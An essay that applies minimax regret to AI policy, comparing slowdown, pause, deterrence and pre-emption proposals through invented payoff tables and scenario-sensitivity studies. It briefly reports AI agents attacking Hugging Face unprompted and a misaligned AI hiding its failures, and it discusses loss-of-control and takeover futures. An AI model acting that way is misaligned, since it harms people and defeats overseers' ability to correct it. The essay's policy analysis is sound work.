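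A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed a different omission, a government takeover of the AI companies. Plan B comes close, since it merges the main American labs into one project under the president's control. But it also includes sabotaging China, and as with the High Road in South Africa, the two parts can't be scored separately. A separate row for a takeover could favor either side, depending on whether the government used its control to race or to slow down.

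### Testing a plan by writing it out

The AI Futures Project defends its method as "scenario scrutiny". It argues that many AI proposals look good in the abstract but stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. People rarely do this to their own proposals, because it might reveal problems, and examining a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. The AI Futures Project chose to start with its own plan, knowing that the detail would give critics more to attack.

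This is a good test of whether a plan makes sense, but a less complete test of whether it is better than another plan, because the story assumes that the government adopts it and carries it out fairly well. Alexander describes the premise as an America that makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally. When Kokotajlo explained the approach on a Lawfare podcast, the host, Kevin Frazier, joked about how convenient it would be to assume that every policy idea became reality.

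The other plans get shorter stories. Plan D leads into the race ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan C into its slowdown ending. Each plan therefore appears mainly in a future written for it, but a payoff table needs an outcome for every plan in every future. An analyst would still have to work out how Plan A does in a world where racing would have been safe, or how Plan D does in a world where China would have signed. Some branches cover ways Plan A could go wrong, such as aggressive Chinese cheating or regulators approving a flawed argument that a system is safe, and these fill a few of the missing cells.

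They have also asked others to supply more. The day after the launch, Larsen called for a large set of competing scenarios and named four plans that might rival Plan A:

- an indefinite halt, with different conditions for resuming;
- domestic regulation first, and an international deal later if it is needed;
- agreements that limit how many AI chips each country has or acquires;
- a single international project to develop frontier AI, with all others kept well behind.

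He also wanted variants of Plan A, including one that answers Davidson by limiting computing power instead of algorithms, and stories for worse plans that would be easier to carry out. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that the group wants to keep rivals off the list. But all four named plans restrain AI development in some way, so even if others wrote all of them, the list would gain mostly cautious options.

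The authors have since changed the options they list. By August they were proposing forms of domestic regulation, including a temporary pause and minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it.

### Worlds where progress stalls

Many critics object that superintelligence is not coming soon and that the plan covers this possibility too briefly. *Introducing Plan A* discusses it only in a short aside near the end. Alexander writes that if AI produces only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other".

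In a regret table, this implies that every option does equally well in a stalled world, so leaving that world out cannot affect the verdict. The claim is too strong, because inspections, chip controls and a pause in training would cost money and delay some useful products even if AI never became dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, concedes more to the objection in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He calls it the strongest and loudest objection, and says that people who believe it should oppose Plan A and anything like it.

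Kokotajlo replies that a stall is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report his view that predictions of AI hitting a wall have a terrible record, since researchers overcame each named barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining possible barrier is AI's need for huge amounts of data, but that this matters less for automating AI research, where developers can generate the data themselves. This is a good reason to give a stall a low probability, but minimax regret does not use probabilities, so his reply justifies omitting the scenario only if a stall is too unlikely to consider at all.

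Other groups have included one. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a scenario called Plateau, in which a shortage of data limits progress and AI remains useful but only for narrow tasks. The scenario has models in 2026 still struggling with basic reasoning tasks. Models have already passed that level, but progress could still stall at a higher one.

Adding a world where AI stalls may help opponents of a slowdown less than they expect. Suppose Build fast scores 15 in that world in the invented table and Restrict scores 10. Restrict's regret there is 5, far below the 60 it already has if AI proves benign, so the verdict does not change. The gap between the two scores would have to be much larger to change it, which is unlikely when there is little progress to delay. The gap would be smaller still for a plan that took effect only after AI passed some measured threshold.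 An analyst who wanted to be fair to supporters of speed would do better to make sure the table includes a world where AI is both powerful and safe.

### An option that does not exist yet

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that society might then need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools to pace everybody together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

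The statement asks governments to make a slowdown possible rather than to start one now. Building the tools for a slowdown would affect a regret calculation even if nobody ever used them. A coordinated slowdown would become a real alternative that belongs in the benchmark, so racing through a hazardous future would have a larger regret.

The signatories mention the danger of runaway progress and the promise of a much better future. They leave out an important uncertainty, which is whether a warning would come in time to use the tools for halting development. In the invented example, suppose the government can build these tools at a cost of 5, continue at full speed, and halt development worldwide if it sees that AI is hazardous. The payoffs are as follows.

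| Option | Benign | Hazardous, with warning | Hazardous, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Restrict | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Build tools and wait | 95 | 75 | −5 | 55 |

Without the last scenario, the largest regret of building tools and waiting is only 5. Including that scenario raises it to 55, slightly less than the largest regret of Restrict, and Restrict becomes the better choice if the tools cost more than 10. Supporters of an early slowdown would add this scenario. Kokotajlo, for example, argues that a capable misaligned AI might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. An opponent of any slowdown would more likely add a future in which governments misuse the tools, perhaps to protect favored companies, which could make even building them look harmful.

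### Does a pause belong on the menu?

Two months later, Amodei set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says two developments convinced him that AI companies must slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet's computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

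The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
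- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

The futures Amodei considers include loss of control, misuse by criminals and terrorists, economic disruption, enormous medical and economic benefits, and an authoritarian state getting powerful AI first. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

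In a second part, published on November 30, he was more explicit about a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The legislation he proposed included a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

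The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes several of the proposals but wants to start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and use Plan B's methods to hold China back. Lifland thinks domestic measures alone will not be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

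In his group's model, if companies applied a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the waiting period alone falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, unless a regulator lengthens it considerably.

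A list of options containing only full speed and short waiting periods would therefore cover a narrow range, like the list of troop increases for Afghanistan. In a future where alignment takes years, both options would do badly, but their regrets would look small because no listed option would do much better. Adding a pause would raise both regrets. An opponent of pausing would want the table to include a future in which the United States stops, negotiations fail and China takes the lead. Lifland's sequence would have a substantial regret in that future, although its plan to resume is meant to limit it.

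Amodei objects that a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable, and these objections affect a regret table differently. If a pause is infeasible, the analyst should leave it out. If it is only undesirable, that is a reason to score it low in most futures, but it still belongs in the benchmark if it is the best option in one of them. Amodei concedes that there is such a future when he says Anthropic would stop if safe development proved impossible. The dispute over which options to include is therefore mainly about feasibility. Amodei and Lifland may also mean different things by a pause, since a permanent worldwide halt is much harder to arrange than a temporary American one.

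Some supporters of a pause make the opposite mistake and list only futures in which it works. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander criticizes people who want individual companies to stop and raise awareness but have no plan if the others keep racing. He favors working for a global pause while preparing a fallback, in which the safety-minded companies jointly use whatever lead they have for alignment research. Stopping alone might have a small regret if it prompted a worldwide agreement. If it did not, the company would have given up a lead it could have used for that research, so including this future makes minimax regret more likely to favor keeping a fallback.

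### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has the shortest list of futures. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. They expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

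The institute's governance team has drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Their reasons are the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. People would keep access to current, safe applications, so the world would forgo only future improvements. This lowers the regret of a halt if AI would have been benign.

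If every plan that leads to superintelligence soon also leads to extinction, a halt wins under almost any rule. An opponent's natural response, adding a future in which superintelligence is safe and cures diseases, may not change the verdict under minimax regret. Suppose extinction scores −1,000 in the invented table. Build fast then has a regret of 1,050 if AI proves hazardous, and Restrict's regret of 60 in the benign future is too small to matter. To change the verdict, an opponent has to challenge the extinction scenario or its score, or find a future in which a halt is comparably disastrous.

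Supporters of a slowdown have themselves suggested some futures that could be added. *Introducing Plan A* warns that the longer the world delays AI, the more it is exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. It also estimates that governments could fail to locate about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using them might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Either possibility could make the regret of a very long halt enormous. Both count much less against a shorter halt, so adding them could favor Plan A over Plan S without helping Plan D.

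MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people using AI to help with alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead. But Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the attempt might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. Kokotajlo says that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If governments could change course in time, an analyst should score Plan A as a policy that includes a later halt, and much of the regret from not halting at once would disappear. Soares thinks governments are unlikely to heed the warning signs, so he would want the analysis to include a future in which they ignore them, which would favor halting at the start.

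## Which futures and plans do opponents of an AI slowdown list?

Opponents of a slowdown start from different views of AI. The Trump administration mainly fears losing to China. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the danger from AI seriously but argues that people alive today could gain from accepting considerable risk. Some academics expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Others think superintelligence could be catastrophic but doubt that a treaty could stop it. An analyst would have to add different futures and plans to each opponent's list.

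### The race with China

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a race for global dominance. If the United States wins, it sets the world's AI standards and gains economic and military strength, along with new drugs, materials and sources of energy. If it loses, a rival gets these advantages. The main choice it presents is between development led by private companies and "onerous regulation" that would hold them back.

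The plan calls for research on how models work and how to control them, tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and preparation for AI incidents. But its introduction describes no future in which the United States wins the race and then loses control of the AI.

Trump made the same case more bluntly in September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to pace frontier development. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called an AI takeover a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He also argued that a slowdown would squander the American lead (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

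Opponents of a slowdown have a serious argument, because a restriction binds only the countries that accept it. If advanced AI gives its first owner a lasting military advantage, the United States could not recover from coming second, and China would then decide how much safety the world got. Trump also said that winning would help address the risks, and a country with a secure lead could slow down later. Even Lifland, who wants a pause, would resume development if China refused a deal and kept racing.

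In the invented table, though, adding the rival future strengthens the case for speed less than this argument suggests. When Build fast and Restrict are the only plans, it raises Restrict's largest regret from 60 to 65, but Build fast was already winning with 50. Calling the danger a hoax has a much larger effect because it removes the hazardous future. Build fast beats Restrict in both remaining futures, so any sensible rule would choose it over Restrict. All-out race would beat both plans if it were also an option.

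A supporter of a slowdown would put the hazardous future back on the list and add a verified slowdown by the United States and China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for government help with international coordination. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI risks, called for the two countries to slow down together. In the table below, the joint slowdown scores 40 in the rival future because inspectors catch China cheating and the United States resumes development with some loss.

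| Option | Benign | Hazardous | Rival overtakes | Largest regret without the joint slowdown | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| Restrict | 40 | 50 | −5 | 65 | 65 |
| Verified joint slowdown | 45 | 75 | 40 | | 55 |

Leaving out the joint slowdown changes the verdict to Build fast. An opponent might reply that inspectors would miss the cheating, so the joint slowdown would score −10 in the rival future. Its largest regret would then be 70, and Restrict would win with 65, because regret in the hazardous future would still be measured against the deal. To make Build fast win again, the opponent would have to show that no deal was available, or that even a deal that held would do much less good.

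The evidence on whether a coordinated slowdown is possible is mixed. Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American attempt at containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, saw little common ground for coordination. But China was also promoting cooperation on AI, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A dialogue is far from a verified slowdown, but it makes one harder to dismiss as impossible.

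David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, suggested another option, that the companies slow down on their own. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This responds to companies that want to slow down but blame the government for not making them, though it does not address Amodei's point that one company's restraint is not enough while the others continue. Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies from newer competitors. An analyst should include a future with regulatory capture, because Restrict would then have serious drawbacks and provide little safety.

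The administration has been less hands-off in practice than Trump has been in his posts. An executive order in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. That same month, the government banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the government had to use export-control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety. In practice, the administration's policy is to go fast and stop a model when officials see a danger. This resembles the "build tools and wait" option with fewer tools, and like that option, it does badly if there is no warning.

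Opponents may also score a harsher policy than the one proposed. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but Amodei's plan lets companies keep training models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, blames part of this confusion on the supporters. He argues that until somebody defines pacing, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that would not appear. Leicht considers a pause a blunder, because development might resume from a worse position, but he sees pacing as different. An analyst should therefore give a waiting period and a halt separate rows in the regret table.

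### Forgone benefits

Some opponents of a slowdown count the people who would die while waiting for advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette because it assumes that people are safe if they don't play, when about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. He instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

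His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching gives more expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile at any risk below about 97 percent.

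Minimax regret would favor launching even more strongly. Never launching superintelligence has a regret of 1,360 years if it is safe, while launching it has a regret of only 40 years if it is deadly. The rule favors launching whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 99 percent, as long as both futures are on the list.

This result depends on the baseline, specifically on whether the table counts deaths that AI could prevent. Omitting them makes a halt look almost harmless, even though a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* could result in up to 620 million such deaths at the current death rate. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths immediately and that slower AI would prevent none in the meantime. Whether ordinary deaths are called natural or blamed on delay makes no difference, since adding the same number to every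 option's payoff in a future leaves all the regrets unchanged.

The two-option menu also leaves out waiting for AI to become safer, which Bostrom considers next. In his basic timing model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. People should wait as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost during the delay. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

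where p is the initial chance of catastrophe, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50 percent, it gives these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
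| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. Giving less weight to distant years and being averse to risk both usually lengthen the best wait. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor generally shortens the best wait, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest just after researchers have a highly capable system to study, so he often recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

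Adding a four-year wait to the list of plans also reverses the minimax-regret verdict if the list of futures includes one in which four years are enough to make a deadly system safe. The following table shows payoffs in expected years of life, using Bostrom's death rates.

| Option | Already safe | Safe after four years | Never safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,271 |
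| Wait four years, then launch | 1,271 | 1,271 | 4 | 129 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Bostrom's figures are therefore a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weak one against a short delay. A supporter of a slowdown would add the middle future, and would probably also object that Bostrom considers only people who already exist. If the table also included future generations, with their existence valued at more than 1,320 extra years of life for each living person, never launching would beat launching now on the two-option menu. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside the analysis aimed at minimizing human extinction risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall.

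Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That description is reasonable for the paper's comparison between building advanced AI now and never building it, but it fits the later models less well. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit a later one, push research into military programs or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. It could also leave the "dry tinder" of unused computing power that Davidson fears under Plan A. Opponents could add any of these futures, but the risks depend on the kind of slowdown. A permanent pause is a serious risk with a global ban but a much smaller one when a company voluntarily spends its lead on safety, an option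 Bostrom finds relatively attractive. He also suggests that China and the United States could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers were idle. This is a version of the joint slowdown missing from the administration's list.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject both the utopian and the catastrophic pictures of superintelligence. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into products and get people to adopt them. They think people and organizations can stay in control during that time without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

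Narayanan and Kapoor begin their policy advice with a conflict between the two views. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, doing so would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Spreading open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release a dangerous system if the other view is right. They doubt that governments can find a compromise between these approaches. They also distrust policies based on estimated probabilities of catastrophe, which they consider too unreliable.

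They would instead have governments choose policies that people with different values can accept and that do little harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also want governments to fund research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty. For catastrophic risks, they favor resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which could be strengthened by better cyber defenses, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

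This resembles minimax regret, but the essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, while a regret calculation needs futures far from the median. If the list includes only a normal future, resilience has little or no regret and drastic restriction has a lot. A supporter of a slowdown would add a future in which AI automates its own development too quickly for society to adapt. It follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument that open models could have a large regret in that future. Cyber defenses and incident reporting would still do some good, so an analyst should score the parts of resilience separately.

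Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than *AI as Normal Technology* suggested. A future in which AI mainly speeds up AI research would in any case need little adoption outside the laboratories. But even very fast progress in the laboratories would not prove that hospitals, courts and factories would change as quickly, so a supporter can still fairly list a normal future.

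The two camps later published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that much more general and powerful AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that transparency and auditing were useful, and that it would be bad if AI secretly improved AI very rapidly. They still disagreed about how likely the more powerful AI was to arrive soon, but an analyst could put both futures in the table and ask the two camps to score the policies in each.

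### Three rejected alternatives and deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is harder to place. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear terrorism, war and loss of control, but oppose a moratorium. They reject three strategies:

- **Hands-off.** Governments put no restrictions on AI developers, models or chips. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this leaves countries exposed to terrorists and to AI that escapes human control.
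- **Moratorium.** Countries stop development, either immediately or when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. The authors reply that armed forces want those very capabilities, and that countries would not trust a treaty without verification.
- **Monopoly.** One government runs a project like the wartime Manhattan Project to get superintelligence first. Rivals would notice its enormous data centers and might attack them.

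"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centers. Knowing this, no country would try. The plan also includes controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and investment in domestic industry.

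All three rejected strategies had real supporters, and the paper gives reasons against each, though the list looks a little like the sets of options Kissinger complained about. The choice of moratorium is weaker, because the version the paper rejects has no verification or credible threat of force, while many supporters of a slowdown want a treaty with inspections and penalties.

Deterrence could provide the threat that such a treaty needs. The missing option is therefore to combine the two, with countries negotiating verified limits and threatening sabotage if anyone breaks them. Plan A in *AI 2040*, with its exposed data centers, works partly this way. If the combination did much better than deterrence alone in a hazardous future, adding it to the list would raise the regret of the latter. If negotiations failed, countries could fall back on deterrence, although they would have lost time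 and perhaps revealed some secrets.

Supporters of a slowdown might also add a future in which deterrence fails because nobody sees the dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power is a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. A rival might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to learn a great deal, because frontier projects need large staffs and huge data centers. Hidden progress would also be a problem for a treaty, though inspectors would have access that spies lack. This future could raise the regret of both deterrence and a treaty without much change in how the two rank. It might help the monopoly strategy most, since a secret project could succeed before anyone attacked it.

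Deterrence is close to a slowdown because it threatens the fastest projects. An analyst sorting proposals into those for and against slowing down would have trouble classifying it and might leave it off both lists.

### One national standard or fifty state laws

People arguing over state AI laws usually present two options. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 discordant state ones. Under pre-emption, federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

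In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Action Plan, published later that month, directed agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules but not to interfere with "prudent laws". The December order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and called for a bill that would override conflicting ones, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

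Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable concern about fifty sets of state rules. Companies offer the same model across the country, so one large state can in effect regulate it for everyone. Start-ups may also be unable to afford the lawyers that big developers use to follow many different laws. If the state rules also slow American companies, the race argument is another reason to replace those rules.

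Defenders of state laws say the menu leaves out several options:

- a federal minimum that states may exceed;
- pre-emption limited to safety rules for frontier models, leaving states free to regulate other uses of AI;
- state laws that stay in force until Congress passes a standard of similar strength;
- similar laws in a few large states, which would give companies much of the consistency they want.

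State rules were already starting to converge in 2025, when New York revised its frontier safety bill to bring it closer to California's new law. Supporters of pre-emption can also point to a missing option, because their critics often compare state laws with no rules at all and leave out a strong national standard that would replace those laws.

The menu also obscures the possibility that Congress will override state laws without writing a good national standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overriding state laws now scores 80 if Congress soon passes a good standard and 10 if it stalls, while keeping state laws permanently scores 35 and 50 in those two futures. With only these two options, minimax regret picks overriding state laws now, because its largest regret is 40 and the other option's is 45. A third option, keeping state laws until a good national standard replaces them, might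 score 70 and 50. Its largest regret would be only 10, so it would win. But if the analyst listed only the future in which Congress passes a good standard, overriding state laws now would beat all the other options.

A stall in Congress was a realistic future in 2026. In mid-September, according to Garekar, Congress was divided and had not attempted a comprehensive AI law. Republican and Democratic leaders agreed that something should be done, but Superville and Tang found that neither House Speaker Mike Johnson nor the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, offered concrete steps. Amodei was still proposing federal legislation at the end of November. The "one national standard" among the listed options was still a proposal then, although several of the state laws it was meant to replace already existed.

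## How can a verdict be tested across alternative sets?

Anyone who suspects that a verdict depends on the lists of scenarios and options can change them and recalculate. Researchers in water management, airport planning and climate economics have run such tests, mostly by changing the scenarios. One team found that the choice of scenarios hardly affected the ranking of the options, and another found that it reversed the result.

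### Tests on a lake, an airport and the climate

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) describe *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* as the first attempt to measure the effect of scenario selection. They used the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town saves money by releasing phosphorus into a lake whose condition worsens sharply past a tipping point. Each option sets how much pollution the town allows in each of the next 100 years. The researchers judged the options separately on peak phosphorus, how often pollution stayed below a critical level, and economic benefit.

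A scenario in this model is a combination of five uncertain numbers: the average natural inflow of pollution, how much that inflow varies, how quickly the lake removes pollution, how quickly it recycles it, and the discount rate. McPhail and colleagues drew 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each, in three ways that imitate common practice:

- *Uniform* sets cover the whole range of every number evenly.
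- *Targeted* sets run from the worst combination of numbers to the best.
- *Diverse* sets cluster around four very different futures, much as climate studies run many variations on a few emissions pathways.

They scored 4,611 options in every scenario and combined each option's scores using 11 measures of robustness, including maximin, the average payoff and minimax regret. Then they compared the three kinds of set, two at a time, to see how much each option's robustness value changed and whether the options kept the same ranking.

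To compare the orders, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b. It checks, for every pair of options, whether both scenario sets put the same one ahead. If there are no ties, it equals

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. The "b" refers to an adjustment for ties.

The robustness values changed a lot, usually by more than 10 percent. The diverse sets differed most from the others, because their clusters missed some levels of performance. The number of scenarios in a set had little effect. But the rankings stayed much the same under most measures. The exceptions were two measures of the shape of an option's distribution of scores, a measure that adds up performance below the median, and maximax, which judges an option by its best result. Maximax gave unstable rankings only for how often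 pollution stayed below the critical level. Nearly every option reached 100 percent in some scenario, so most tied and tiny changes altered their order.

McPhail and colleagues neither discuss minimax regret separately nor name it as an exception, so it presumably followed the general pattern, in which the scenario set strongly affects the size of an option's largest regret but has much less effect on the order of the options. This is the most reassuring evidence available for anyone worried about strategic framing.

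*Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) provides contrary evidence from a comparison of two plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The fixed plan opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to smaller airports, regardless of demand. The adaptive plan prepares for both steps but takes them only when traffic, noise or wind conditions reach a set trigger. The researchers simulated 30 years under 40 combinations of assumptions, with 50 random paths of demand for each.

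The adaptive plan had a narrower range of results on most measures. After 30 years, the area exposed to heavy noise was between 7 and 38 square kilometers, compared with 2 to 44 under the fixed plan. But because the adaptive plan limits flights when noise spreads, the airport might turn away more traffic, up to about 948,000 flights in total instead of 540,000. In the 2012 version of the study, as McPhail and colleagues summarize it, the fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. The airport researchers did not use minimax regret, but adding a scenario with demand far from the forecast could reverse a minimax-regret verdict in the same way.

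The lake and airport results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. All 300 lake sets came from the same ranges of the same five numbers, so McPhail and colleagues were testing different ways of sampling an agreed range, while the airport study changed the range.

Only the third study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), used minimax regret as its main rule. It built 100 climate-economy models by combining five storylines about population and growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale carbon removal becomes possible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. It then calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, and the regret of each path in all 100 models.

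The minimax-regret rule selected a path that reaches full decarbonization in 2050. When Rennels and colleagues treated the models as equally likely and maximized average welfare, full decarbonization came nearly 30 years later. The results differed because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

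The highest regrets came from models in which warming slows economic growth persistently, instead of only reducing output in the year it occurs. One of the five damage estimates works this way, so it appears in 20 of the 100 models. Rennels and colleagues checked that their main findings held under a higher discount rate, and that minimizing the average regret also led to full decarbonization in 2050. They did not report what happens when those 20 models are removed. The selected path might well be slower without them, which would mean that a result drawn from 100 models depends heavily on one contested assumption. A critic who finds lasting damage to growth implausible would want to see that calculation.

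Menu dependence is much less of a problem in this study because the menu already contains the best path for every model. Adding another path that respects the study's limits on how fast emissions can fall could not raise any benchmark. DeCanio and colleagues built their menu in a similar way.

### How far the results apply to AI

According to McPhail and colleagues, people who write scenarios by hand, as coherent stories, usually produce about three to nine. Published lists of AI futures are often shorter, with two to five. Removing one scenario from a set of 100 usually leaves similar ones, but removing one of three can eliminate a whole kind of future, such as every future in which AI is dangerous. The finding that the number of scenarios mattered little therefore provides almost no evidence about lists this short, because the smallest lake set had 20 scenarios.

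With many options, rank correlation also hides a change in the top-ranked option, which is the change that matters most here. With 4,611 options, there are more than 10 million pairs. If a new scenario set swapped the top two options and changed nothing else, the correlation would stay above 0.999999, although the verdict would be different. With four options, the same swap would lower it to 0.67, and with two options it would fall from 1 to −1. In the lake case, the top two schedules may be so similar that swapping them is harmless, but Build fast and Restrict are not similar.

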